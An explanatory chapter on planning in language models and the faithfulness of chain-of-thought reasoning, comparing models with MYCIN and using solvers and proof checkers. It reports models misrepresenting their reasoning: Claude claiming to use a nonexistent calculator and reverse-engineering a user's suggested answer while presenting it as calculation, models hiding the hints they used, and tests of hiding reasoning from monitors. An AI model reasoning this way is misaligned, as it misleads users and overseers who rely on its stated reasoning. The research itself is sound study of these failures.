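Language models write one token at a time, but they may prepare for later words. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line about "a powerful habit". In tests on 25 poems, they inserted a feature for an unrelated word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

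This supports a strategic explanation of the word "like", which the model wrote partly because it led towards "rabbit". The General Problem Solver could report the same kind of reason when it subtracted a term in order to divide later. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Smaller models often write without planning ahead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on the same line. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no sign that it had prepared for "habit" before the last moment. Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the rest did not clearly fit either description. In one task, the model was sorting a list by the second item in each entry, which is selected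 with a "1" because programmers count from zero. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens early. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket too soon and the program failed its test.

Later studies reach different conclusions about how common planning is, partly because they test for different things. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A representation of the future word must help cause the model to write that word, and must also shape the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must write "an" before "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models they examined, the smallest always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion weights usually wrote "an" when it was right, partly because of its features for "accountant". But in rhyming couplets, the same models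 mostly met only the first condition. Changing the rhyme features could change the last word, but the rest of the new line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old line had.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded that planning is universal. In 23 open models, altering the activity at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Without steering, Gemma2 9B continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

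The position of the change matters because, if researchers alter the activity on the word "wing", the model may simply refer back to that word when it produces the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the last word with the line break after it. A probe could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each of three families. But when they replaced the activity there with activity from a different poem, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models continued to rely on the last word. As with the Sokoban network, the models did not always use the information that a probe could read.

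In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Claude's line-break mechanism in four small open models and did not find it. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original result applies rather than a refutation, since the models were much smaller than Claude and the tools less powerful.

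Together, these studies are good evidence that some models plan some rhymes, but they don't support a general claim that language models work out the end of a sentence before they begin it.

### Reasoning on the page

A model can also plan in writing. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models did much better on arithmetic problems when they first wrote out their steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by trial and error to write long chains of thought before answering. Asked for two numbers that add up to 13 and multiply to 36, a model might write:

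```
Try 6 and 7. The product is 42, which is too big.
Try 5 and 8. The product is 40, still too big.
Try 4 and 9. The product is 36, and the sum is 13.
The numbers are 4 and 9.
```

This looks like the record of a search. The model generates possible answers, tests them and uses each failure to choose the next answer to try. Writing the steps down helps because the network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Once it has written "42, which is too big", it can read that result while it works on the next step.

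The last two lines justify the answer regardless of what happened inside the network, since anyone can multiply 4 by 9. But the Logic Theorist's printout came from a routine that recorded what the program did, and this text does not. The same network writes the failed attempts and the final answer, so it could have found 4 and 9 immediately and added the first two lines because reasoning usually looks like that.

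Lindsey and colleagues examined calculations by Claude that looked equally sensible on the page. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really did use the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph suggested that it was guessing.

In the third problem, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user mentioned getting 4 as the answer. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, this number came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. (The cosine is about 0.76, if the angle is in radians.) When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

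The Logic Theorist also worked backwards from its target result, but its steps had to connect that result to something already known. Claude chose a step that would lead to the user's answer and presented it as a calculation.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

Most people can't draw an attribution graph of a commercial model, so researchers developed a test that needs only its output. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model changes its answer to A, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

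Miles Turpin and colleagues used a version of this test in 2023 and found that models often wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers without mentioning what had biased them toward those answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

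*Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to a broad range of open-weight reasoning models and finds the same kind of omission. The most faithful model scored 50 percentage points higher than the least faithful, and faithfulness also depended on the type of hint. Longer training or a larger network doesn't guarantee a particular level of faithfulness, so anyone relying on a model's reasoning has to test that model.

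The test measures whether the text leaves out an important cause, so a low score does not mean that everything in the reasoning is false. A model can use a hint to choose between two answers and then write an argument that does affect what it writes next. *Lie to Me* cites work by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that reasoning can be faithful without explicitly mentioning the hint. Even so, the omission could be a serious problem for a doctor or judge reading the argument.

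The hints in these tests are also so easy to use that a network can copy the answer "A" without writing anything down. Two studies in the summer of 2025 looked at harder cases. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks that they could not do without written reasoning, and found that the models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read the reasoning. The evaluation group METR replaced simple hints with ones that models had to work out, and found that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hints.

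This makes sense if the model does some of its computation in the text. A model that has to decode a cipher to read a hint will probably write down the decoding. Written reasoning is therefore most informative about work too long for the network to do internally. That limit shifts as models improve, and they may need to write down less.

Some researchers are trying to check a model's written reasoning against its internal computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each written step and uses it to judge whether the step is correct. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses graphs of selected sentences to look for written reasoning that departs from the internal computation. Both methods depend on imitations of the model, so they could miss whatever the imitations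 fail to capture.

### The text that ran

MYCIN's explanations were faithful because it translated the same rules that its inference engine had run. A language model differs at almost every point:

| | MYCIN | Language model on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the knowledge? | In about 500 readable rules | In weights that each contribute to many facts |
| What produces the answer? | The inference engine applies the rules | The network processes the prompt and anything it has written so far |
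| What does the user read? | A translation of the rules that ran | New text from the same network |
| What happens when someone corrects a fact? | The advice and the explanation change together | The answer may change without the explanation, and other answers may change too |
| Why did it reject an alternative? | It can name the condition that failed | It can write a reason, which may be invented |

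Written reasoning falls between the two, because the model takes its own earlier text as input and may depend on it. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The final answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. The effect of a sentence in a chain of thought therefore depends on how the network uses it, whereas a rule in MYCIN had a fixed effect whenever its conditions held.

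MYCIN's knowledge was limited to infections, while a language model covers many subjects and can usually supply the medical justifications that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. But a language model's explanation, unlike MYCIN's, is not guaranteed to match what the program did.

### Adding a knowledge base, a solver or a proof checker

One way to recover the guarantee is to have the model write something that another program runs. If Claude had sent "cos(23423)" to a real calculator, a log would record the request and the result, so a reader would not need to trust Claude's description of either.

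The simplest way to give a language model facts is to supply them as text. A program searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt, and the model answers with citations. This makes facts easy to correct. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether models given a new fact also updated related facts, and found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model's weights.

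A citation shows that a passage was available, but not that the model used it. Suppose a model answers "Austin" and cites an encyclopedia. If someone changes the passage to say "Houston" and the model still answers "Austin", the answer probably came from its weights. Citing the changed passage would then be misleading, even though a user might well prefer a model that ignores a false passage. Jonas Wallat and colleagues reported in 2025 that models sometimes add a supporting citation to an answer they already had.

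With a solver, the separation is cleaner. The model translates a problem into clauses and the solver does the search, so the clauses really are the text that ran. The weak point is the translation. Take the seminar from the section on solvers, where a means that it is on Monday and b that it is in the main hall:

| Requirement | Correct clause | Mistaken translation |
|---|---|---|
| It is on Monday | a | a |
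| If it is on Monday, it is in the main hall | not a or b | a or not b |
| It is not in the main hall | not b | not b |

The correct clauses conflict, but with the mistaken one, the solver reports that a Monday seminar outside the main hall is allowed. Every step it took is valid and can be inspected, but it solved the wrong problem. Someone who knows the notation can find the mistake by reading three short clauses, much as Bar-Hillel could dispute a line of McCarthy's program. Finding it among three thousand clauses would be much harder.

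Proof checkers provide the strongest guarantee. AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, combines a language model with a search like AlphaZero's. The model proposes steps in Lean, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. A proof that Lean accepts is correct whether or not it faithfully describes how the model produced it.

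As with AlphaZero, the search tree can show which steps the program tried, but not why the network preferred them. The English text around a formal proof is also not guaranteed to match it, as the mismatches between OpenAI's October papers and their Lean versions showed.
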